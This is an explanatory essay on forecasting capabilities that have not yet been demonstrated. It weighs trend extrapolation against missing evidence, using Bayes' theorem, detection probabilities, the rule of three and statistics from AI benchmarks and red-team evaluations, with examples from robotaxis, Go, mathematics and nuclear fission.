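# Undemonstrated capabilities and trend extrapolation in forecasting

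## The question and the distinctions it needs

Technology forecasters try to predict when a technology will be able to do something it cannot do yet. They mostly use two kinds of evidence: the record of progress so far, such as falling costs or rising test scores, and whether anyone has demonstrated the capability. These often conflict, as when a measured quantity has climbed for years and will soon reach the level at which people expect a new capability, but nobody has demonstrated that capability.

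The doubters in such a dispute are sometimes right. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told investors he felt very confident that the company would have robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, the following year. He expected more than a million of them on the road in 2020, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* (2019), but Tesla had none by the end of that year.

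In the board game Go, by contrast, computers improved sooner than experts expected. Go has far too many possible positions for the brute-force search that had beaten the world champion at chess, and until 2015 computers played it only as well as amateurs. Silver and Hassabis (2016) recall in *AlphaGo* that experts thought a win over an elite professional was at least ten years away. Their program beat a professional in October 2015 and one of the strongest players in the world the following March.

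So forecasters can make two errors. They can dismiss a capability that is near because it hasn't been demonstrated, or expect one that is far off because a trend line leads to it. (Musk's promise is not a pure example of the second error, because he was selling the cars and had reasons for optimism besides a trend.) A rule that prevents one error tends to cause the other. Someone who believes in a capability only after seeing it will never fall for a promise like Musk's, but every real advance will surprise them, because they wait until it is too late to forecast it.

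The question is how much the fact that nobody has demonstrated X should lower the probability of X within the next few years. The answer may be "hardly at all" in one case and "almost to zero" in another. A forecaster may also doubt X because it would cost too much or because regulators would forbid it, but those reasons need to be assessed separately. The question covers only the next few years. Hardly anyone thinks that the lack of a demonstration today is much evidence about the year 2100.

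### Four claims that get confused

Let X be driving passengers across a city with nobody at the wheel. People who say that X "is here", or that it "is coming", may mean any of four things:

- X is physically possible: no law of nature rules it out.
- Some system can do X, whether or not anyone outside the laboratory knows about it.
- Someone has demonstrated X, in a public instance that others can check.
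- X is dependable and in use: failures are rare enough, and the price and the law favourable enough, for people to rely on it.

Knowing that a capability is possible helps very little in predicting when it will arrive. Nothing in physics ruled out a professional-strength Go program in 1970, but nobody could infer from that when to expect one.

The gap between gaining an ability and demonstrating it is usually shorter, but the two are separate events. AlphaGo won its first match against a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, in private between 5 and 9 October 2015, and Silver and Hassabis announced the result on 27 January 2016. For more than three months, anyone who based an argument on no program ever having beaten a professional was relying on a false premise, and had no way to find out. That delay matters a good deal for a forecast about next spring, though hardly at all for one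 that covers ten years.

The gap between a demonstration and dependable use can be much wider and is easy to miss, as press reports of Musk's promise show. In Bloomberg News' *Musk* (2019), he says that a million Teslas "fully capable of driving themselves" would be on the road by the middle of 2020, which is a claim about what the cars could do. The CBS version, a million robotaxis, is a claim about a working business. The cars could have met the first claim and still failed the second for lack of permits, insurance or customers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is an example of actual use, with a driverless service running in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

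Forecasts about mathematics show most clearly how much a forecast depends on the exact claim. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven famous open problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked its standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) how probable it was that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, and explained his answers in an interview with Reynolds, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

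The jump from 2% to 40% in three years comes mostly from the definition of "solved" rather than from a belief in some sudden advance around 2028. Mayland noticed that "solved" meant accepted by the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* sets three conditions before the institute will consider a solution: publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years since publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. To count by 2027, a solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025 and win approval as soon as the two years were up. For the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem with a settled prize, Mayland puts the wait between publication and the institute's announcement at seven years. He could therefore dismiss 2027 almost without considering how good AI was at mathematics.

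Then, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven. He had found it with an AI model, and a computer had checked it step by step. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called this "a moment of enormous historic significance". It predicts that reaching "rigorous human understanding" of the proof will be arduous, and defends the unhurried pace of the institute's evaluation. Under the two-year rule, the institute cannot award the prize before the last weeks of 2028.

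The 2% forecast still looks excellent for the question actually asked, but it would have been terrible if the question had been whether AI would help to prove a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, because that happened more than a year before the deadline. It would have been a serious mistake to read the figure as an expert's opinion of what AI could do. Mayland's 40% for 2030 was about twice the panel's median, and he suspected that the prize rules might be lowering the other panelists' forecasts. He also warned that a loosely worded question may produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

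Careful wording helps, but it doesn't always make a forecast reliable. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked in two ways when machines would outdo people at everything. Respondents gave a date of 2047 for human-level AI, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that they gave an even chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers by 2116. The answers differ by 69 years although the questions are nearly the same, a gap the paper calls surprising. The question about occupations came with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but perhaps respondents pictured adoption anyway once they had whole occupations in mind.

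For these reasons, "arrival" will mean the date at which a stated capability exists to a stated standard. Without a standard, the date is ambiguous. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a strict standard for artificial general intelligence. The system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, so a system with all of the required skill could miss the standard on price alone. The median expert thought it 80% probable that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and if so expected the agreement in 2050.

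### One success or very few failures

Tasks differ in how many failures are acceptable. A single-success task counts as done once any attempt succeeds. Proving a theorem is the standard example, since a correct proof is valid however many other attempts fail. A dependable-performance task, such as driving with passengers, counts as done only when failures are very rare.

How reliable a system must be depends on whether the task requires one success or an unbroken run of them. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proving some theorem on each independent attempt. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the system will very probably find a proof, and a 1% success rate may be good enough for mathematics. Now suppose a car completes 99% of its trips without a serious mistake. Its chance of completing 300 trips without one is also about 5%, so a 99% success rate is nowhere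 near good enough for a taxi.

A first demonstration therefore settles much more for a theorem than for a self-driving car. Once a proof has been checked, the theorem is proved. One successful drive across a city shows that the car can sometimes make the trip, but gives almost no information about how often it would fail.

### Trends, thresholds and precursors

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by assuming that a measured quantity will keep changing as it has changed so far. Mayland used it to forecast the growth of robotaxis. Autonomous vehicles provided an estimated 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024, and he judged that this share was doubling every year. He therefore forecast 2.2% for 2027, after three doublings, and 17.3% for 2030, after six. The panel's experts had a median forecast of 7.3% for 2027, which matches tripling every year. Mayland knew that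 an accident and a regulatory backlash could cause a year without growth, which would halve his figure for 2030.

Driverless trips were already happening when Mayland made that forecast, so he only had to predict how many more there would be. Forecasting a capability that nobody has seen also requires assuming that it will appear when the measured quantity reaches a particular level, called the threshold.

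The AI evaluator METR, for example, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes at a given success rate. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a model would manage tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at that success rate was an hour and a half. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a new model at three hours and six minutes, about what both groups had expected the record to be at the end of the year.

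Here the trend was, if anything, running ahead of the forecasts. But someone forecasting when AI can replace a working programmer still has to decide whether eight hours is the right threshold, and whether an 80% success rate, or one failure in every five tasks, is high enough. The curve doesn't determine either. Two people who agree on every measurement and on the slope may still forecast dates many years apart because one puts the threshold at a day's work and the other at a month's.

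A precursor is a partial or lesser result that would probably be seen before the full capability if arrival were near. For a driverless taxi service, one precursor is a car that completes ordinary trips with a safety driver ready to take over. Precursors matter because "nobody has shown X" covers very different situations. It was true of robotaxis when cars could not follow a lane, and it was still true when they could drive for hours with little for the safety driver to do. A lesser result is a poor precursor if the technology could easily arrive without it or if developers would keep it to themselves. Its absence is then only weak evidence that arrival is far off.

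### Probability and odds

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%, that measures how confident someone is that something will happen. A single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong, since even events with a probability of 2% happen about one time in fifty. Testing a forecaster's probabilities therefore takes a long record of forecasts and outcomes. About a fifth of the events that a good forecaster gives a 20% probability should happen.

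Odds are another way to express a probability. Cochrane (2022), a network that reviews medical evidence, gives the example of 24 people who drink coffee, six of whom get a headache. The probability of a headache is 6 out of 24, or 25%. The odds compare the six who got a headache with the 18 who did not, which gives 6 to 18, or 1 to 3. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*). A probability of 50% is therefore odds of 1 to 1, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1.

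Odds are worth the trouble because evidence acts on them by simple multiplication. A piece of evidence against X divides the odds on X by some number, and the stronger the evidence, the larger the number. What that does to the probability depends on where the forecaster began:

| Probability before | After evidence that halves the odds | After evidence that divides the odds by ten |
|---|---|---|
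| 90% | 82% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% |

Suppose two people agree that a missing demonstration halves the odds of X. If one began at 90%, on the strength of a steady trend, and the other at 10%, they end at about 82% and 5%. They still disagree because of what they believed before they considered the missing demonstration. The question of how far the absence should lower the probability of X therefore narrows to what number it should divide the odds by.

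## How much a missing demonstration can show

A missing demonstration can be evidence against X, despite the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If the saying were true, a missing demonstration would leave the odds of X unchanged, and forecasters could ignore it.

The saying seems to come from geology. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces it to 1895, when Thomas Sheppard was arguing that glaciers had carried certain foreign rocks into England. Henry Howorth thought Danish pirates had brought the rocks as anchors. He asked where the ridge of debris was that a great glacier should have left at its front edge. Sheppard replied that there was already a candidate for the ridge, and that the ice could have existed even without one. He then quoted the saying, crediting it to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell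 himself argued from absence when he denied that the sea had once covered the land. He reasoned that the sea would have left traces all over the country, and geologists had found hardly any.

Bell could consistently hold both views. Someone who sits under a tin roof and hears nothing can conclude that it isn't raining, but learns nothing about whether there is a storm on Jupiter. In *Arguments from Ignorance*, Walton (1995) defended some arguments from missing evidence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, explains that on Walton's analysis such arguments depend on the premise "if this were true, I would have evidence of it". Under the tin roof, that premise is true of the rain but not of the storm.

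For most technologies, the premise is not clearly true or false. If a driverless taxi service were a year away, outsiders would probably have seen some sign of it. Because this is only probable, it takes some mathematics to work out how much the lack of a sign shows.

### Bayes' theorem and the failed search

Bayes' theorem is the rule for changing a probability in the light of an observation. For a hypothesis H and an observation O, its odds form is:

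odds of H after O = odds of H before O × P(O | H) / P(O | not H)

P(O | H) means the probability of O if H is true. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as probable the observation is under one hypothesis as under its rival. If an observation is three times as probable when H is false as when it is true, making that observation divides the odds of H by three.

Stephens uses the theorem to prove that a failed search lowers the probability of what someone was looking for. His example is a bear that may have visited his cabin, where the evidence would be tracks in the snow. The proof needs three conditions:

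- Uncertainty: the searcher is not already certain that a bear came.
- Genuine evidence: tracks are more probable if a bear came than if none did.
- Total evidence: the searcher takes account of everything else they know. If a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is just as probable with a bear as without one.

The searcher either finds tracks or doesn't, so the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one, whether or not a bear has come. If finding tracks is more probable when a bear has come, then finding none must be less probable when a bear has come. The likelihood ratio for "no tracks" is therefore below one, so finding no tracks lowers the odds that a bear has come.

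Someone must also have looked. A person who stays indoors will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, so the second condition fails. Likewise, the fact that no AI system has proved a particular theorem is evidence about AI's ability only if someone has had a system try to prove it.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. A person's current probability for H is a weighted average of the probability they will hold if the evidence turns up and the one they will hold if it doesn't. If one of those is higher than the current probability, the other has to be lower. So a forecaster who would become more confident after seeing a prototype must become at least slightly less confident after looking for one and finding none.

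Yudkowsky's example of someone breaking this rule is Earl Warren, then California's attorney general. In February 1942 Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that saboteurs were waiting for their moment. Saboteurs might wait, but people who are not saboteurs are even less likely to commit sabotage. A forecaster makes the same mistake by treating a lack of public progress as a sign that a secret laboratory is about to succeed. Secrecy can make the lack of public progress almost worthless as evidence against near arrival, but only unusual conditions would make it evidence in favour.

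### From source to trace to observation

Stephens points out that his proof gives only the direction of the change. The philosopher Elliott Sober worked out the size of the change by breaking the path from hypothesis to evidence into a chain of source, trace and observation. In his main example, the source is a common ancestor of two species, the trace is a creature intermediate in form, and the observation is a fossil of that creature.

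Two numbers matter. The first, *a*, is the detection probability, the chance that people would have seen the trace by now if it exists. The second, *q*, is the chance that the trace exists even if the hypothesis is false. Suppose also that a true hypothesis guarantees the trace. Then:

- If the hypothesis is true, the trace exists, and the chance that nobody has seen it is 1 − *a*.
- If the hypothesis is false, the chance that the trace exists and someone has seen it is *qa*, so the chance that nobody has seen one is 1 − *qa*.

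Seeing nothing therefore favours the rival hypothesis by a factor of (1 − *qa*)/(1 − *a*).

In forecasting, the source is the hypothesis that arrival is near, the trace is a precursor, and the observation is somebody outside the project seeing the precursor. In the driverless taxi example, the precursor is cars with safety drivers. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds that the service is near and sets *q*, the chance that such cars exist even though the service is far off, at 0.2.

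If the cars would be hard to hide, so *a* is 0.9, then seeing none divides the odds of near arrival by 0.82/0.1, or 8.2. The probability falls from 50% to about 11%. If developers test on private land and publish nothing, *a* might be 0.1. The same observation then divides the odds by 0.98/0.9, or 1.09, and the probability falls only to about 48%.

The probability of seeing a precursor is *a* if arrival is near and *qa* if it isn't. When one is seen, however, *a* cancels, and the odds that arrival is near rise by a factor of 1/*q*. In this example, the odds rise fivefold, which takes the probability from 50% to 83% however hard the cars were to spot.

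### Where the model fits forecasting badly

Unlike an ancestor, which produces its intermediate descendants, a taxi service that opens next year can't produce its own precursors. So "arrival is near" has to refer to the present state of the technology, which leads to the precursor and later to the arrival. The same algebra then applies.

The guarantee is harder to keep. Gradual evolution from a common ancestor must pass through intermediate forms, but a technology may skip a stage that everyone expected. Suppose near arrival produces the precursor only 80% of the time, with the other numbers unchanged:

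| Detection probability | Near arrival, if it guarantees the precursor | Near arrival, if it produces the precursor 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 21% |

In the right-hand column, the probability stays at or above 20% even if detection is perfect. One missing precursor therefore justifies moving from even odds to "almost certainly not soon" only if the forecaster is very sure that the technology cannot arrive without it.

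Sober also assumes that a fossil of a given age and kind is equally easy to find whichever hypothesis is true, but companies may behave differently when they are close to success. If they would reveal the precursor with probability 0.9 when arrival is far off but only 0.3 when it is near, seeing nothing leaves the probability of near arrival at 46%. If they would reveal it with probability only 0.1 when arrival is near, seeing nothing raises the probability to 52%. Reasoning like Warren's would be correct in this unusual case, which requires developers near success to be so secretive that a visible precursor suggests success is far off.

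Several missing precursors can be much stronger evidence than one. Bell relied on this when he argued that if the sea had been there, some kinds of trace would have survived even if others had not. If three independent precursors each have a detection probability of 0.5, each absence divides the odds by 1.8, and all three lower the probability from 50% to about 15%. But if one company would be keeping all three secret, the second and third absences add very little to the first.

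### Who decides the detection probability?

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of *a*, and people can disagree about that for a long time. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, Strevens (2008) uses this disagreement to partly defend the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He accepts that it is evidence, but proposes that statisticians who repeat the saying mean that it is not *objective* evidence. He counts evidence as objective to the extent that people agree on the likelihood ratio.

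When an expedition finds an intermediate fossil, the disputed chances of fossilisation and discovery largely cancel out, as *a* did above, but they don't when it finds nothing. These chances depend on how the creature lived, where it died and what happened to the rock afterwards, and scientists disagree about all three. So everyone can agree that the failed search counts against the creature's existence and still not know whether to keep looking.

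Strevens says that he is interpreting the slogan rather than defending it. Taken strictly, it would mean that no amount of fruitless searching short of searching everywhere counts as scientific evidence, which he calls "a rather extreme doctrine". Scientists can perhaps accept it, since they can leave a question open. A forecaster has to give a number, and that number depends on *a* even when *a* is unknown. It is better to estimate *a* from past cases. For example, AlphaGo's first win over a professional stayed private for more than three months. One case proves little, but a few dozen would give a fair idea of how long results in a field stay hidden.

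Brewer's objection comes from sciences in which *a* is always low. Geologists disagree by billions of years about when the Earth's plates began to move. Many think blueschist, a type of rock, forms only where one plate slides beneath another, and they have found none from before the Neoproterozoic era, which began about a billion years ago. Robert Stern infers from the absence of blueschist and other rocks that the present episode of plate movement began in that era. On Sober's account, the absence should count for very little because so few traces survive from so long ago. Brewer thinks geologists should treat it as evidence anyway, because doing so pushes them to investigate their assumptions, for example by asking whether erosion or a hotter Earth destroyed the older rock.

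This is a good reason to do the research, but not a reason to change the probability before doing it. Stern is in effect arguing that *a* is high. He reasons that erosion affects the various telltale rocks differently, so if it had wiped out the record, their frequencies would not rise and fall together as they do. He also points to evidence of plate movement that survives from a still older period, which suggests that evidence from the years between would have survived too. Sober's account requires this kind of argument. Forecasters could do the same by listing the reasons a precursor might be missing even though arrival is near, then checking each one.

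### The fire-alarm argument

Perhaps the best-known case for expecting little warning comes from Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have no such alarm, and the part of his argument that concerns forecasting runs roughly as follows:

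1. Major technologies often seem decades away a few years before they arrive, even to the people who go on to build them.
2. The people who know the most determine the date. Everyone else judges from average knowledge, and cannot see what the leading project has worked out.
3. Experts judge difficulty by today's tools. In machine learning, Yudkowsky estimates, one graduate student can do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.
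4. Experts who confidently place AGI far off have no detailed model behind their confidence. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers.
5. So the world will look to most experts, until very near the end, much as it looked long before, and every sign along the way will be open to dispute.

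In terms of Bayes' theorem, Yudkowsky is arguing that experts are almost as likely to say "I don't see how to do this" when arrival is near as when it is far, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the statement is hardly evidence. A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Just before the winning roll, the player still expects to need 20 more rolls.

The first premise rests on historical anecdotes of varying quality. Yudkowsky reports that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. This anecdote is fairly well supported, though it comes from Wilbur's own recollection in a 1908 speech, when the story made the achievement sound more impressive.

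Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is a poorer example. Yudkowsky says he dismissed "net energy from atomic fission" as moonshine in 1933, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. According to the newspaper report reproduced by Today in Science History, Rutherford said anyone who expected power from "transformation of these atoms" was talking moonshine. He was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons, and he was perfectly right about those, according to the physics blog Backreaction (2011). He also limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal", according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*. His remark supports the third premise, about judging by today's tools, much better than the first.

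Yudkowsky writes that in 1939, three years before Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear chain reaction, Fermi was 90% confident that one in uranium was impossible. The source is *The Intellectual Migration*, which includes the reminiscences of Leo Szilard, the physicist who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933. Szilard recalls that Fermi answered the idea with "Nuts!", then called it a "remote possibility", and when pressed put that at 10%. Yudkowsky's figure matches Szilard's recollection, but Fermi gave it before anyone had checked whether splitting uranium releases the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Within weeks, on 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn ran the experiment and saw the neutrons, as did Fermi's own group. This precursor appeared more than three years before the first reactor, and Fermi spent the following months working with Szilard on how to build one.

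Szilard himself would have made a better example for Yudkowsky. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction, because he couldn't make it work. He learned of the discovery of fission a couple of weeks later.

Even accurate anecdotes have a selection problem, because people retell the pessimism of inventors who went on to succeed. The likelihood ratio depends on how often experts say "decades away" when a technology is far off and how often they say it when the technology is near. Suppose they say it 95% of the time when it's true. If they also say it in 80% of cases two years before arrival, hearing it lowers a forecaster's probability that the technology is near from 50% to only 46%. If they say it in 20% of those cases, the probability falls to 17%. The Wright and Fermi stories are compatible with both the 80% and the 20% rate.

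Yudkowsky concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. His point is that the two situations, with the technology near or far off, feel the same to people at the time. People have also made the opposite error, predicting AI too early. A commenter in MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of his essay observed that AI had been "ten years away" for longer than the commenter had been alive.

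The AI researcher Grace (2021) disputes the idea that the world will look the same until AGI arrives. She expects the evidence and the public discussion of it to keep developing until then, with people becoming concerned at different points. She notes that real fire alarms often fail to get anyone to act, and that people have acted on other dangers without an alarm. For example, governments began restricting ozone-damaging chemicals after a 1976 scientific report, which followed years of worry among a smaller group. A reader commenting on *Beyond fire alarms*, the version of Grace's essay on the forum LessWrong, replied that the rarity of alarms does not refute Yudkowsky, since he can agree that they are rare and still think this is a serious problem.

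Yudkowsky and Grace are partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky is mostly concerned with whether everyone will agree on what a sign means, and Grace with whether there will be signs at all. In the case of fission, there were signs, but people didn't agree on what they meant. A French team published its own detection of the neutrons in *Nature* in March 1939, and noted that a chain reaction might follow. When Fermi went to Washington to explain the possibilities to the US Navy, one of the Navy's advisers telephoned a colleague to ask who he was and whether he was a Fascist, and nothing came of the visit.

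## What a failed test shows

When nobody outside a project has seen any progress, a forecaster has to guess the detection probability. The evidence is easier to judge when someone has tried the task and counted the attempts. If a system has failed all 20 attempts, the forecaster can calculate how likely that result would be at any given success rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the success rate at which so many failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

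(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a system fails all 20 attempts at a task, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its success rate at 15%, and the exact bound is 13.9%. A system that succeeds one time in ten would fail all 20 attempts 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). So 20 failures are good evidence that a system doesn't usually succeed, but weak evidence that it doesn't succeed occasionally.

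| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a system with a 1% rate scores zero | Chance that a system with a 0.1% rate scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost none | 5% |

A test's power is the chance that it would produce at least one success if the system had a given success rate. Twenty attempts have a power of 88% if the rate is 10%, but only 18% if the rate is 1%.

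Success rates this low do occur. In early 2026, a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, showed success rates of one to two per cent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. At 1.5%, someone who made 20 attempts would have had a 74% chance of seeing no successes, even though AI was solving some of these problems at the time.

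The rule became well known through medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. In a hypothetical example from 1983, a new dye for medical scans has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule puts the risk below 1.8%. The old dye harmed 0.15% of patients, so the new one could be ten times as dangerous and still fit the data.

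The probability that the rate is below the bound depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand as well as on the data, so "95% confidence" does not mean a 95% probability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows this with the same dye. It starts from a belief that the new dye was probably about as safe as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, there was a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.11%, compared with the rule's limit of 1.8%.

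Starting from no opinion doesn't solve the problem, because statisticians represent having no opinion in several ways. After 20 failures, these give 95% upper limits on the success rate ranging from almost zero to 13.3%. The rule of three is therefore most useful for showing which success rates a test could easily have missed.

### Thousands of later attempts

A driverless taxi that completes only 1% of its trips is useless, but a system with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt will probably prove it within a few hundred attempts. Twenty failures in a row are therefore enough to show that the taxi is unreliable, but not that the system can't prove the theorem.

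If a proof is easy to attempt, somebody may well make thousands more attempts. To be 95% confident that 1,000 later attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing a success, a tester would first need to see about 58,000 failures.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a much smaller test of this kind in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025). FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch randomly picked ten problems that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had not solved in 32 attempts, and ran the model 100 more times on each. GPT-5 solved none of them. Epoch concluded that 100 more attempts at each unsolved problem would not let GPT-5 solve many more.

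That is right if a gold mine means most of the unsolved problems. But the rule of three applies to problems as well as to attempts, and ten problems is a small sample. Even if 100 more attempts at each unsolved problem would have solved 26% of them, a random sample of ten would have included none of that 26% about 5% of the time.

The conclusion also applied only to the models of that month. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 87% on the main set of problems and 88% on the hardest, according to Digital Applied (2026). Epoch had meanwhile corrected 135 problems and removed twelve, and judging by the scores, the errors had apparently been penalising correct answers. If the answer key is wrong, a system can fail any number of times on a problem it can solve. Medical reviewers face a similar difficulty when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*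 advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

The results of more attempts are even harder to predict when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a system's average success rate is 1%. If it has a 1% chance on every problem, 300 attempts at each will solve about 95% of them. If it has a 10% chance on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest, the same number of attempts will solve only a tenth. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes the general point that using the average can overstate success over many attempts.

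Between these extremes, success rates may be spread out smoothly, with many close to zero. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) shows that if they follow a beta distribution, the share of problems still unsolved after *k* attempts eventually falls in proportion to *k*^(−α), where α depends on how many problems have success rates near zero. With α at 0.5, for example, testers must quadruple their attempts to halve the unsolved share, so further attempts keep solving new problems, but at a declining rate.

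Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, used this pattern to predict the results of many attempts from a few. Their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. However, they assume that every problem has some chance of success, so their method can't distinguish a very hard problem from one the system will never solve.

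Without such an assumption, the counts provide little information about the problems that remain unsolved. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) analysed a small model that had made 128 attempts at each of 1,060 mathematics problems and solved 89% of the problems at least once. The share it could solve with unlimited attempts might therefore be anywhere from 89% to 100%.

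### The evidence in a null result

The rule of three gives a bound, but a forecaster also needs to know how much a null result should change the odds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) works this out for tests in which people try to get harmful output from a model. A "success" in these tests is a harmful response, but the mathematics is the same for any capability.

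Kaur measures evidence in bits. One bit of evidence for a hypothesis doubles its odds, two bits quadruple them, and three bits multiply them by eight. Evidence against it divides the odds in the same way. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *q*₁ if the system has the capability, and *q*₀ if it doesn't. After *n* independent failures, the evidence against the capability is:

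bits = *n* × log₂[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)]

Kaur's main examples use 520 attempts, the size of a widely used set of test prompts, and compare a given rate with one half as high. Many forecasters would rather compare it with zero, meaning that the system can't do the task at all. The same formula covers both:

| Success rate in question | Evidence against it if the rival rate is half as high | Evidence against it if the rival rate is zero |
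|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits (divides the odds by 14) | 7.5 bits (divides the odds by 186) |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits (divides the odds by 1.3) | 0.75 bits (divides the odds by 1.7) |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits (divides the odds by 1.03) | 0.08 bits (divides the odds by 1.05) |

If a success rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, 520 failures lower the probability that it is 1% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same number of failures lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%. Dividing the odds of the higher rate by ten takes 458 failures in the first case and 4,602 in the second. Kaur takes 100,000 attempts as the most anyone could feasibly run. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even that many failures would not halve its odds.

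Kaur also finds that no successes in 520 attempts would be stronger evidence against a 1% success rate than a single success would be. A system with a 1% rate should succeed about five times, so a single success also favours a lower rate. However, one confirmed success is enough to show that a system can do the task at all.

### A sharper test beats a larger one

The formula depends on the gap between *q*₁ and *q*₀ as well as on the number of attempts. For example, a Go program of professional strength might beat a certain amateur in 90% of games, and a weaker program might win 10%. A single loss to the amateur then divides the odds that a program has professional strength by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. Kaur calculates that if the two success rates were instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 failures to provide as much evidence.

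Even when capable systems usually pass a test, a failure is evidence against capability only if weaker systems fail more often. If weaker programs beat the amateur 85% of the time, five losses in a row provide only 2.92 bits, less than one loss in the first case. If they win 90% of the time, the same rate as capable systems, the games provide no evidence.

To estimate *q*₁, how often a system with the capability passes, testers need a positive control, a system already known to have the capability. If the control also fails most of the time, a new system's failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference systems but almost never report how often those systems pass. Estimating *q*₀, how often a system without the capability would pass anyway, can be even harder.

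### When can testers conclude that a capability is absent?

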